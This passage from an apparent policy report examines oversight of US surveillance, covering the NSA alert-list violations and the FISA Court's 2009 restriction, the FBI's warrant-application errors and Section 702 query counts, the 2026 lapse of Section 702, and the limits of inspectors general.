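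The court had believed the opposite because the NSA reported in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list had met the standard. The agency repeated this description in similar form in every later report, most recently in December 2008. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but none of them corrected it.

The NSA said that its lawyers and technical staff had used the same words to mean different things, and that nobody at the agency fully understood the system's technical workings. It also said that some staff had thought the court's rules covered only "archived" data, and so did not apply to records still on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA itself decided when to archive a record, so on that reading it could have chosen whether to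 follow the rules.

Walton noticed a more plausible cause in the NSA's own filing. The agency's lawyers had approved the alert list because it resembled how the NSA handled its other collections, which the court's rules did not cover. If that was the cause, the agency had treated Americans' phone records like any other intelligence. The software's history fits this account, since the NSA built the list when a presidential authorisation was the only rule and kept it running after a judge had imposed stricter ones.

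The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court listed other breaches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They did not realise which database they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to confirm that they wanted these records. One analyst failed to install the change and searched with five more unapproved numbers. Around the end of the year, when the change was fully in place, two others searched with 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009 the NSA discovered another automated tool that had been making unapproved searches since May 2006.

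It is hard to say how much of this was misconduct and how much was error. The NSA broke binding rules for more than two and a half years and gave a court false information about it. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which saw the classified files, found no evidence of bad faith and blamed the programme's size and technical complexity. That is a real improvement on MINARET, in which the agency deliberately monitored political dissidents. Still, people whose records are searched may be little safer with an agency that doesn't know what its own software is doing than with one that ignores the rules.

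### Access withdrawn and returned

Walton's first response, in January 2009, was to tell the government to name every official who had known that the alert list contained unreviewed numbers (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). In February the government reported new technical safeguards and argued that the court need not do anything more.

Walton disagreed. His order of 2 March for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". He wrote that the court needed every confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply before approving such a programme, and that it "no longer has such confidence". Software fixes did not reassure him, since earlier ones had not prevented hundreds of further violations.

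The phone companies kept sending records, but the NSA now needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search for intelligence, and had to explain why that number met the standard. If there was an imminent threat to someone's life, the NSA could search first and inform the court by five o'clock on the next business day. Technical staff could still use the data to test and repair the system.

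To regain normal access, the government had to finish a full review of how the NSA handled the records and then file a report containing:

- a sworn statement from the FBI's director on the programme's value to national security
- the results of the review, including any new violations
- an account of the repairs, with a sworn statement that tests had shown the technical ones to work
- the rules and oversight procedures that it proposed for the future

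Walton wanted the statement on value because the evidence so far was thin. In nearly three years the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports based on the records. The government cited three preliminary investigations as examples of what the reports had led to, but Walton observed that merely opening an investigation did not seem very significant. His order, which punished nobody, let collection continue because officials had repeatedly sworn that it was vital and the court had already ruled it lawful if the NSA followed the rules.

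The review found more problems while the restriction was in force. On 30 April the NSA told the Justice Department that analysts had still been searching and storing the data in breach of the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. In June the government admitted that the NSA had put search results, including information about Americans, into a database that other intelligence agencies could open. Walton then demanded a weekly list of everything from the programme that the NSA shared outside the agency. In July the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order BR 09-09* (2009) kept the restriction in place.

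The government filed its report in August. On 3 September Walton let the NSA go back to approving its own searches, under more detailed rules. At the end of October he allowed analysts to share results with other NSA staff who had the right training and permissions. Homan (2014) notes in a summary for the Clearinghouse that problems with the privacy rules continued into the next round of the case.

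According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the September decision was based on the NSA's own review, a report from the government, and sworn statements by the heads of the NSA and the FBI. Walton had made the agency test its repairs and swear to the results, which was more than the court had required before. But his evidence that the NSA had become reliable still came from the government, whose earlier reports had been wrong. The board later recommended giving the court more outside technical help.

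The NSA's conduct after 2009 suggests that the withdrawal had an effect. Over the next four years the government reported ten types of violation, most of them isolated. One analyst mistyped an email address and sent results to the wrong person. A report due on a Friday arrived the following Monday. The more serious incidents involved nearly 3,000 files of call records that the NSA should have destroyed, and many credit-card numbers that a phone company had sent by mistake. An agency that reports a late filing is probably not missing many breaches as large as the alert list, although outsiders could judge this only from the agency's own account.

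### The leak and the privacy board's findings

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the programme, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In August Judge Claire Eagan issued the first opinion in which the FISA Court explained why it thought the collection was legal. By then the court had been approving the programme for seven years.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise it. It gave four grounds:

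- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nearly all the nation's calls could not be "relevant" to an investigation unless the word lost its ordinary meaning.
- The section did not allow orders for records that companies had yet to create.
- It let the FBI obtain records and gave the NSA no power to collect anything.

The board also concluded that the programme broke the law restricting what phone companies may share. The government had argued that Congress endorsed the court's reading by twice extending Section 215 unchanged. The board replied that an extension could not override the plain words of a statute, especially when the public could not know how officials were interpreting it.

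The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records helped officials rule out American links to foreign plots. The board accepted that this saved effort, but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's phone records.

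Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed that the programme was illegal. Cook also objected to how the majority had judged the programme's usefulness, according to Free Government Information, a website about access to official documents. Many FISA Court judges had approved the collection too, so the majority's legal view was contestable. That view gained support in May 2015, when a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection.

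The findings on usefulness also cast doubt on Walton's 2009 decision to let collection continue, which he made largely because the government swore that it was vital. Five years later, an independent body that saw the secret evidence found that the programme had achieved very little. The officials may well have believed what they swore, but they ran the programme and had reason to think well of it.

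### Did supervision work?

*DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013), a statement by James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, described violations that the NSA had discovered, reported to the court and to Congress, and resolved. There is reason for caution about his account, because in March 2013 he had told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans, an answer he later admitted was wrong. The statement also omits that a question from Justice Department lawyers led to the discovery of the alert-list problem. But much of it holds up. The NSA's own review found several of the other violations. Less than seven weeks after hearing about the alert list, the court overrode the government's objections and took away a power that officials called vital. The harm may also have been modest, since the NSA checked all 275 of its reports to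 the FBI and found none that resulted from a search on an unapproved number.

The opposite reading starts from Walton's admission in his order that the court "must rely heavily on the government to monitor this program". The court had no other source of information, so for about 29 months, from August 2006 to January 2009, it relied on a false description of the alert list and renewed the programme about ten times. The violations came to light when lawyers from another department happened to attend the relevant briefing. If they had missed it, the court might have gone on renewing the programme for years.

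Both readings are partly right. Official channels did eventually uncover breaches of the programme's rules once it was under the court's supervision, but they did little to expose programmes that arguably had no legal basis. SHAMROCK lasted thirty years, until Congress followed up newspaper reports about another agency. The warrantless interception lasted four years before a newspaper revealed it. The legal argument for collecting phone records faced no serious public challenge for seven years, until Snowden's leak. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board noted in a 2020 report that the court's interpretation met wider scrutiny only after the programme became public.

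More information for Congress would not have solved this. According to Clapper's statement, Congress received the court's 2009 orders at the time. Officials also wrote reports on bulk collection for Congress in 2009 and 2011, when Section 215 was due for renewal, and Congress renewed it both times. The government published those reports after the leak, according to the law-research site beSpacific. Langston (2015) argues in *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Congress's hearings had become deferential again, as they were before the Church Committee. Members who had accepted the programme in secret had little reason to question its legality, and the people who would have done so did not know it existed.

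The failure to test the programme's legality seems more serious than a breach like the alert list, which affects only some of the people in a database. An unlawful programme affects all of them, even if every analyst obeys the rules. A low count of violations at the NSA is therefore evidence that it follows its instructions carefully, but almost no evidence that the instructions are lawful. The same caution applies to the NSA's present powers over AI models, which are governed by partly secret rules.

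### The successor programme

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within two steps of a particular number. Except in emergencies, the FISA Court first had to agree that the number met the suspicion standard, so Walton's temporary restriction became the normal rule. The act also allowed the court to appoint outside lawyers for cases that raised new legal questions, and it required the government to consider publishing the court's important opinions. These changes dealt with the weaknesses that had let the 2006 approval go unchallenged. In its 2020 report, the privacy board concluded that the new programme did have a basis in law.

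Phone companies still sent the NSA some call records that it had no authority to receive. The agency could not separate them from the rest, so in June 2018 it announced that it was deleting all the call records it had obtained under the act since 2015. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

The NSA behaved much better in 2018 than in 2009. It told the public about the problem and deleted three years of data, whereas in 2009 the government had argued that technical repairs were enough. The new law and the memory of the leak may explain the difference, but the NSA was also giving up much less. It had dropped its internet-metadata programme in 2011, after serious violations there too and after concluding that the data were of limited value. By 2018 it had reason to think the same about phone records. The deletion is therefore weak evidence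 of how the NSA would respond to a breach involving a power it wanted to keep.

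## The FBI's warrant applications and database searches

Outsiders have measured the FBI's misconduct more closely than the NSA's. Since 2007, Justice Department auditors have repeatedly checked FBI files and counted the errors. The government also publishes how often FBI staff search intercepted messages for information about Americans. It is hard to tell from these counts whether reforms changed the FBI's conduct, partly because nobody was counting the searches made with one FBI tool, which overseers learned of in 2024.

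### COINTELPRO and the 1976 guidelines

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes meant to disrupt political movements. The targets included the Communist Party, the Ku Klux Klan, civil-rights leaders, Black nationalist groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, pressed employers to dismiss activists and spread false rumours that group members were informers. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from his hotel rooms, with an unsigned letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

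In March 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers. This led the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, to shut down COINTELPRO the next month. The Church Committee later found that headquarters had approved more than 2,000 separate actions under the programmes.

Attorney General Edward Levi responded with written guidelines in 1976. They required agents to have "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that a person or group was or might be using force in violation of federal law before opening a full domestic-security investigation, and they set short time limits on lesser inquiries. The FBI had more than 20,000 domestic-security investigations open in 1973 and only a few hundred by late 1976, although much of the drop came before the guidelines took effect.

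Congress considered putting such limits into a statutory charter for the FBI, but a bill introduced in 1979 never passed. The limits therefore remained rules that any attorney general could rewrite, and three of them did:

- In 1983 William French Smith lowered the threshold to facts that "reasonably indicate" a violent criminal enterprise, and let agents investigate people who advocated crime.
- In 2002, after the 11 September attacks, John Ashcroft let agents visit public places and events to look for terrorism without any lead, and gave field offices more time for preliminary inquiries.
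- In 2008 Michael Mukasey created the "assessment", an inquiry that needs an authorised purpose but no particular facts about the person. Agents conducting one can follow people in public and send informants to gather information about them.

Each change had a defensible reason. Ashcroft, for example, argued that agents hunting terrorists should be free to go where any citizen could. But together, and without a vote in Congress, the changes removed the most important part of Levi's rules, the requirement that agents have facts about a person before looking into that person's life.

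Loosening the FBI's rules did not bring back COINTELPRO. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of Greenpeace, a peace centre in Pittsburgh and other advocacy groups, and found that agents had not chosen them for their politics. The review also found that the FBI had weak grounds for some of the investigations and had given Congress an inaccurate account of one of them.

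Compliance with the current rules is hard to judge. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined assessments and found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the policy (GAO 2026). The FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably undercounts breaches, but had not looked into whether other tools could find more. Justice Department auditors visit each field office about once every four years and check a sample of its national-security assessments.

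### Letters without a judge

The inspector general's 2007 review of national security letters showed how large such an undercount can be. These letters let the FBI demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Before the Patriot Act of 2001, the FBI needed specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agents. The act required only that the records be relevant to a national-security investigation. The FBI made about 8,500 requests in 2000 and about 143,000 in the three years from 2003 to 2005.

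For those three years, the FBI had reported 26 possible violations from the whole bureau. The inspector general's staff then read 77 investigative files, containing 293 letters, at four field offices. They found 22 unreported possible violations in 17 of the files. Four offices out of 56 are too few to give a reliable national rate. Still, those 293 letters contained almost as many unreported possible violations as the FBI had reported from tens of thousands of letters, so its own reporting must have missed most of them.

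The review also found more than 700 "exigent letters", in which FBI staff cited an emergency to ask phone companies for records immediately. Many of these letters promised a subpoena that nobody had requested, and some were sent when there was no emergency. The inspector general blamed carelessness, confusion and poor training, and found no criminal misconduct.

### Auditing the applications

To wiretap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the FBI normally has to show the FISA Court probable cause to believe the person is an agent of a foreign power. There is no opposing party to correct mistakes, so the judge depends on the application being accurate and complete. Since 2001 the FBI's "Woods procedures" have required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement in an application.

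In December 2019 the inspector general reported on the FBI's four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. After reviewing more than a million documents and interviewing more than 100 witnesses, his team identified 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For instance, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and had given it information about Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to state that Page was "not a source", and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the wider investigation, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

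The Page case drew attention because it was politically explosive, so it could not show how common such errors were. The inspector general examined 29 more applications, all concerning Americans or US residents, from eight field offices. The inspector general's memorandum describes the sample as "judgmentally selected" from more than 700 applications made over five years, although Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020) called it random. The auditors kept roughly the same mix of counterterrorism and counterintelligence cases as the full set.

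The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of the 29 applications. In the other 25, the auditors compared each factual statement with the documents in the file and counted as an error any statement that the file contradicted or did not adequately support. All 25 had apparent errors, about twenty each on average. The Justice Department and the FBI then did their own investigation of the 29 applications and reported 209 errors to the court.

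The department classed four of those errors, about 2%, as material, meaning they could have influenced the court's decision on probable cause. Many of the rest were wrong dates, misspellings or small departures from the source. In the final report of September 2021, the inspector general added that supporting files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications the court had approved since 2015.

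Neither the 17 significant errors in the four Page applications nor the four material errors in the 29 audited applications give a reliable error rate for FBI applications. Page's case received far more scrutiny than an ordinary application would. The count for the 29 may be too low, because an auditor who checks statements against a file will not notice a fact that the FBI left out of both, and omissions were among the worst failings in the Page applications. The department that submitted the 29 applications also decided which errors were material. The missing files do show, however, that the FBI was not following its main safeguard consistently.

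### Searches for Americans' messages

Errors in warrant applications affect people the FBI has asked a judge to let it monitor, while searches of Section 702 data can affect anyone who has exchanged messages with a foreign target. The FBI received this data for only about 3.7% of targets in 2024, according to the Justice Department inspector general's latest report on the subject, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). FBI staff can search the data they receive for an American by name, phone number or email address.

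A search is lawful only if the person running it is looking for foreign intelligence, has specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and designs it to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. Reviews in the first years after 2008 found few problems. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers discovered a growing number of improper searches, many by people who misunderstood these requirements. A "batch" function, which ran many names under one justification, multiplied their mistakes. In March 2017, against its lawyers' advice, the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to its buildings and systems.

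In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as it was applying them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court noted that the FBI, unlike the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, did not make staff write down why each search for an American was justified. The FBI began requiring a justification in 2019, but let staff choose one from a menu.

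The improper searches continued. DOJ OIG lists searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, people suspected of involvement in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The staff who ran them had no specific reason to expect that they would return foreign intelligence. In September 2021 the court called the FBI's problems "substantial and persistent". The FBI had also reported that over three months it ran no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The court said this "strains credulity", the phrase Judge Walton had used in 2009 about the NSA's explanation.

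### The changes of 2021 and 2022

The FBI then changed its software as well as its instructions. Its systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, a default meant to stop staff from missing signs of an attack. In June and August 2021 the FBI reversed this default, so that users had to choose to include the data. From June, batches of 100 or more searches needed a lawyer's approval. That autumn the FBI replaced the menu of reasons for a search with a box for a written explanation.

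In 2022 the FBI made annual training a condition of access to the database and required its deputy director's approval for searches about politicians, political organisations and journalists. In 2023 it added penalties for repeated negligence and extended the approval rule to all batch searches.

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote many of these rules into law, so attorneys general could no longer remove them alone, as they had removed Levi's rules. The law also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American, and required the Justice Department to audit all searches for Americans within 180 days. It banned searches solely for evidence of a crime, with a few exceptions. But the audit requirement would end by 20 April 2026.

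According to official figures, compliance improved greatly after the 2021 changes. The FBI's internal auditors reported in 2023 that 82% of the searches they sampled from before the changes had met the standard, compared with 96% afterwards. A later government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for searches that the FBI had identified as concerning Americans and the Justice Department had reviewed. DOJ OIG concluded that the FBI no longer appeared to be running improper searches for Americans on a wide scale. Most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors.

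For the review behind that conclusion, the inspector general's office interviewed 26 people and studied records covering one year from April 2024, but did not judge individual searches. It relied on the judgments of Justice Department lawyers, who had also found many of the earlier violations. Dan Bongino, who had become the FBI's deputy director near the end of that period, declined to be interviewed. Given the FBI's history, the inspector general's office would not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past".

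### Why the number of searches fell

The number of searches for Americans fell even more dramatically than the violation rate.

| Year | Reported searches for Americans | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3 million | Large batches; Section 702 data included by default for half the year or more |
| 2022 | about 119,000 | First full year of the new default settings |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Wider approval rules and penalties |
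| 2024 | 5,518 | Excludes searches made with a filtering tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Reportedly excludes searches made with a similar tool |

The first three figures come from the annual reports of the Director of National Intelligence. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) gives the 2024 figure. The last comes from an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

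A change in counting explains some of the fall in the government's originally published figures. The government first reported about 3.4 million searches for 2021, counting every repeated search for the same name or number. It then began counting each search term only once. Under the old method, the 2022 figure would have been about 204,000 instead of 119,000. The table uses the new method for every year and still shows a 96% fall between 2021 and 2022, so the change in method cannot explain most of the decline.

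Much of the drop in 2022 probably came from a change to the search software and from a few unusual batches of searches the year before. About 1.9 million of the searches in 2021 were part of an effort to find possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. Many others happened only because staff searching another database had failed to switch Section 702 off. Changing that default protected Americans' privacy without requiring FBI staff to be more scrupulous. This counts in the reform's favour, because a default keeps working after trained staff leave.

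Some of the searches that the FBI stopped running during the later decline may have been ones it should have run. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that they were very concerned about the decline, because staff who avoid proper searches could miss a threat. His report gives their opinions about the causes but does not analyse them. Fear of discipline and the extra paperwork are plausible explanations. Either could also make the violation rate look better if staff gave up the doubtful searches first.

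The filtering tool is a more serious problem for the 2024 figures. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), Justice Department overseers discovered in August 2024 that the FBI was using the tool to search Section 702 data without counting the searches. Nobody recorded the reasons for those searches, approved them in advance or audited them, though the law required all three. The department told the FISA Court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on surveillance, argues that the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable.

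The legal problem depends on what counts as a search. The statute defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve communications from a system. Filtering a foreign target's correspondence to show only messages exchanged with one American takes away as much of that American's privacy as typing in their name would, though an analyst might think of it as sorting material already on the screen.

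Suppose, using invented numbers, that FBI staff ran 5,518 searches that auditors could see, of which 1.1% were violations, and another 5,518 through the filter, of which 10% were. The true violation rate would be about 5.6%, five times the reported one. Nobody knows whether the filtered searches were worse, but without approvals or written reasons there was less to prevent improper ones.

The fall in violations still looks largely real. The FISA Court said in 2023 that the FBI seemed to be applying the standard better, and that the government had reported nothing comparable to the earlier mass searches. But it also noted that reviewers had seen only a fraction of all searches. The changes to defaults and batches removed known causes of error, which makes the improvement easier to believe than if the FBI had only promised to do better. The 90% fall in searches between 2023 and 2024 deserves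 much less trust, because it coincided with the use of a tool whose searches were not counted.

Language models could make searches even harder to count. Current safeguards depend on somebody entering a name or number, which leaves a record for auditors. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) points out that an analyst could ask a model who is organising a protest. The model could identify someone from the meaning of their messages without anyone entering that person's name. Unless the rules also cover what the model retrieves, the official number of searches could fall while the FBI learned more about more people.

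### Is the tool worth it?

The government argues that Section 702 is indispensable. It says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). The FBI says it needs to search the data for Americans because many of those it searches for are victims or potential victims. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then its director, told Congress that such searches had helped the FBI find out which parts of a US transport hub's network Chinese hackers were targeting, and warn the operators. Waiting for a warrant could delay such a warning, and a victim's name gives a judge no evidence of wrongdoing.

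These arguments are stronger than the ones officials made for collecting phone records in bulk. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found almost no benefit from the phone-records programme, judged Section 702 valuable in 2014 and 2023. But the briefing figure covers the whole programme, which is mostly surveillance of foreigners. In its 2023 report, the board's majority noted that the government had offered little to justify the FBI's nearly five million searches for Americans from 2019 to 2022. Two members dissented from the report.

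Critics want the FBI to obtain a court order before it reads Americans' messages. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, made closing this "loophole" a minimum condition for renewal. Roth reported in *FBI's warrantless 'backdoor' searches ruled unconstitutional* that a federal judge, in a ruling unsealed in January 2025, held that the FBI's warrantless searches had violated the Fourth Amendment. Exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent would meet part of the FBI's objection to a court-order requirement, but they would not help when the FBI has to search to find out who the victims are.

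### A secret ruling and a lapsed law

The FISA Court approved the programme for another year on 17 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's sources in *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). The ruling remains classified. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the judge objected to tools agencies built to help analysts process the messages. According to the Brennan Center's account of the press reports, the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the one it switched off in 2025, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA also had such tools. If this account is right, the figure of 7,413 for 2025 is also incomplete.

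The Justice Department's role matters more than the size of the undercount because its lawyers had found most of the FBI's earlier violations, and the inspector general relied on their judgement. If they accepted that searches through a filter did not need the usual approvals and records, those searches would not have appeared in their audits. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, told the Senate that past governments had worked with the court to fix such problems, and cited press reports that the current one was appealing against the ruling (Congressional Record, 2026).

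Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702 without the public having seen the ruling. The provision was due to expire in April, and Congress extended the deadline to June. Around the time of the extension, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to declassify the opinion and publish it by 15 May. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from Senator Wyden's office, presented this request as a concession he had won. The administration did not publish the opinion by that date. In a letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and directed senators to a classified letter with the details.

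President Trump made renewal harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing-finance official and political loyalist, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). On 5 June, seven Senate Republicans joined the Democrats to block an extension from advancing, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later, the House failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

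Surveillance has continued since the lapse because the law's transition rules keep existing orders in force until they expire, which lets agencies collect until 17 March 2027. The FISA Court also keeps its supervisory role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The nine months between the lapse and the end of collection give agencies time to prepare and lawmakers time to negotiate new limits.

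The administration has still not published the ruling. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it missed the legal deadline for declassification in September. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide misconduct. Outsiders cannot yet tell how serious the underlying violations were. But missing a legal deadline is also a failure to follow the rules, and withholding the ruling keeps the public from checking the FBI's claim to have improved.

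Supporters of renewal want to pass it before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also favours acting quickly, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them. As of late November, Congress had not settled the matter.

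If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service notes that in June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The limits in such an order would be as easy for a later administration to loosen as Levi's guidelines were.

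## Inspectors general and the agencies that resist them

Much of what the public knows about the FBI's conduct since 2001 comes from the Justice Department's inspector general. An inspector general works inside a US agency, with a separate staff, and audits and investigates that agency. The federal government now has 70, including one at the NSA. They can read files that most judges, reporters and members of Congress never see, so they are a natural check on any power over AI that an agency uses in secret. But agencies have sometimes resisted them successfully, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed 18 inspectors general at once.

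### How the office works

The modern inspector general's office grew out of a scandal over wasted money at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, where congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak auditing in the mid-1970s. Congress gave that department an inspector general in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 created twelve more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), the Senate committee behind the act wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when auditors work under the person whose programmes they audit.

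The president appoints half of the 70 inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, and the heads of mostly smaller bodies appoint the rest. The law requires both to choose people for integrity and skill, without regard to party. Whoever appoints an inspector general can generally remove them, but a president must normally tell Congress 30 days in advance and give a substantive reason. The NSA came under the 1978 act only in 2010. At first the agency's head appointed its inspector general, but since 2014 the president has held that power.

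Inspectors general report both to the head of their agency and to Congress. Twice a year they give the agency head a report on their work, which the head must forward to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but may not change the text. If an inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must forward that report within seven days. The agency therefore sees the findings before Congress does, which gives it time to prepare a defence, but it cannot lawfully withhold them.

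The 1978 act also gives inspectors general a right to their agency's records, the power to subpoena documents and control over their own hiring. Employees can bring complaints to an inspector general, whose office must protect their identities. Most inspectors general cannot compel testimony from people outside the government, so an official who resigns can usually refuse to talk. An agency head may block an audit only in some cases, for reasons of national security. This exception matters most at intelligence agencies, where nearly all work involves national security.

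Inspectors general cannot dismiss an official, compensate a victim or order an agency to stop doing something. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, traces their influence mostly to norms. They can publish their findings, draw criticism of the agency from Congress and the press, and refer suspected crimes to law-enforcement agencies. If the agency ignores a recommendation, the inspector general can list it as outstanding in the next report to Congress, but the system depends on someone else having the power and the will to act.

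### Evidence of their effect

Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, has studied what inspectors general do for people whose rights a security agency has violated. These people have few other remedies. Sinnar (2012) explained in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* that courts often dismiss their cases because they cannot prove that the government watched them or because the government invokes state secrets, and that Congress struggles to get information.

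The following year, Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* examined in detail major investigations since 2001, including reviews of the FBI's national security letters, the detention of immigrants after the 11 September attacks and the CIA's interrogations. The best investigations revealed a great deal about secret practices and identified violations that no court had reviewed. Weaker ones avoided the hard legal questions. Even the good ones seldom led to a remedy for the people harmed or consequences for senior officials.

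Case studies suit this question because a review's value depends on what it uncovered and what happened next. But case studies of large investigations cover only the cases in which an inspector general decided to act, so they cannot show how many abuses the offices missed or how the agencies would have behaved without oversight from those offices.

The figures inspectors general publish about their own work mostly concern money. Their joint council announced more than $25 billion in potential savings for the 2017 financial year. Agencies realise such savings only if they follow the recommendations, and an office that audits large benefit programmes will always have more savings to find than one that audits an intelligence agency. Stopping an unlawful search saves the government almost no money, so savings figures barely reflect that work. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group,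 has long complained that the required statistics count outputs, such as the value of disallowed spending, and show little about whether programmes improved. It made a similar complaint about inspectors general's reviews of one another, which check whether an office followed professional standards.

People also disagree about how much damage a vacancy does. In 2016 the council told Senate leaders that a permanent inspector general has more authority to set policy and that people will inevitably see that person as more independent. Critics add that an acting official who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending the agency's head. In a 2018 survey by the Government Accountability Office, however, some inspectors general and their staff said that acting inspectors general have the same legal powers, meet the same standards and usually come from the office's career staff. The survey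 measured the opinions of people with a professional interest in the answer. Comparing the same offices' findings before and during vacancies would give better evidence, but even those results would be hard to interpret because a vacancy often coincides with other trouble.

A strong inspector general can make an agency look worse than a less closely watched one. The Justice Department has had an inspector general since 1988, but the office gained full authority to investigate the FBI only in 2001. Its reviews of the FBI's national security letters and warrant applications followed. For most of the 2000s, the NSA's inspector general had no statutory independence. Anyone comparing the two agencies by their inspectors' published findings would conclude that the FBI broke the rules far more often. Perhaps it did, but at least part of the gap comes from who was investigating and how freely they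 could publish.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents on a network the agency had set up in a building it had leased in Virginia. The two sides agreed that the staff would have a separate drive for their own work.

By early 2014 the CIA suspected that the Senate staff had obtained an internal review of the interrogation documents, which the agency had not meant to share. CIA employees searched the committee's side of the network to find out how. CIA director John Brennan told the committee's leaders about the search in January. The agency also reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. When the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, publicly accused the CIA that March, Brennan said of the hacking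 charge that "nothing could be further from the truth".

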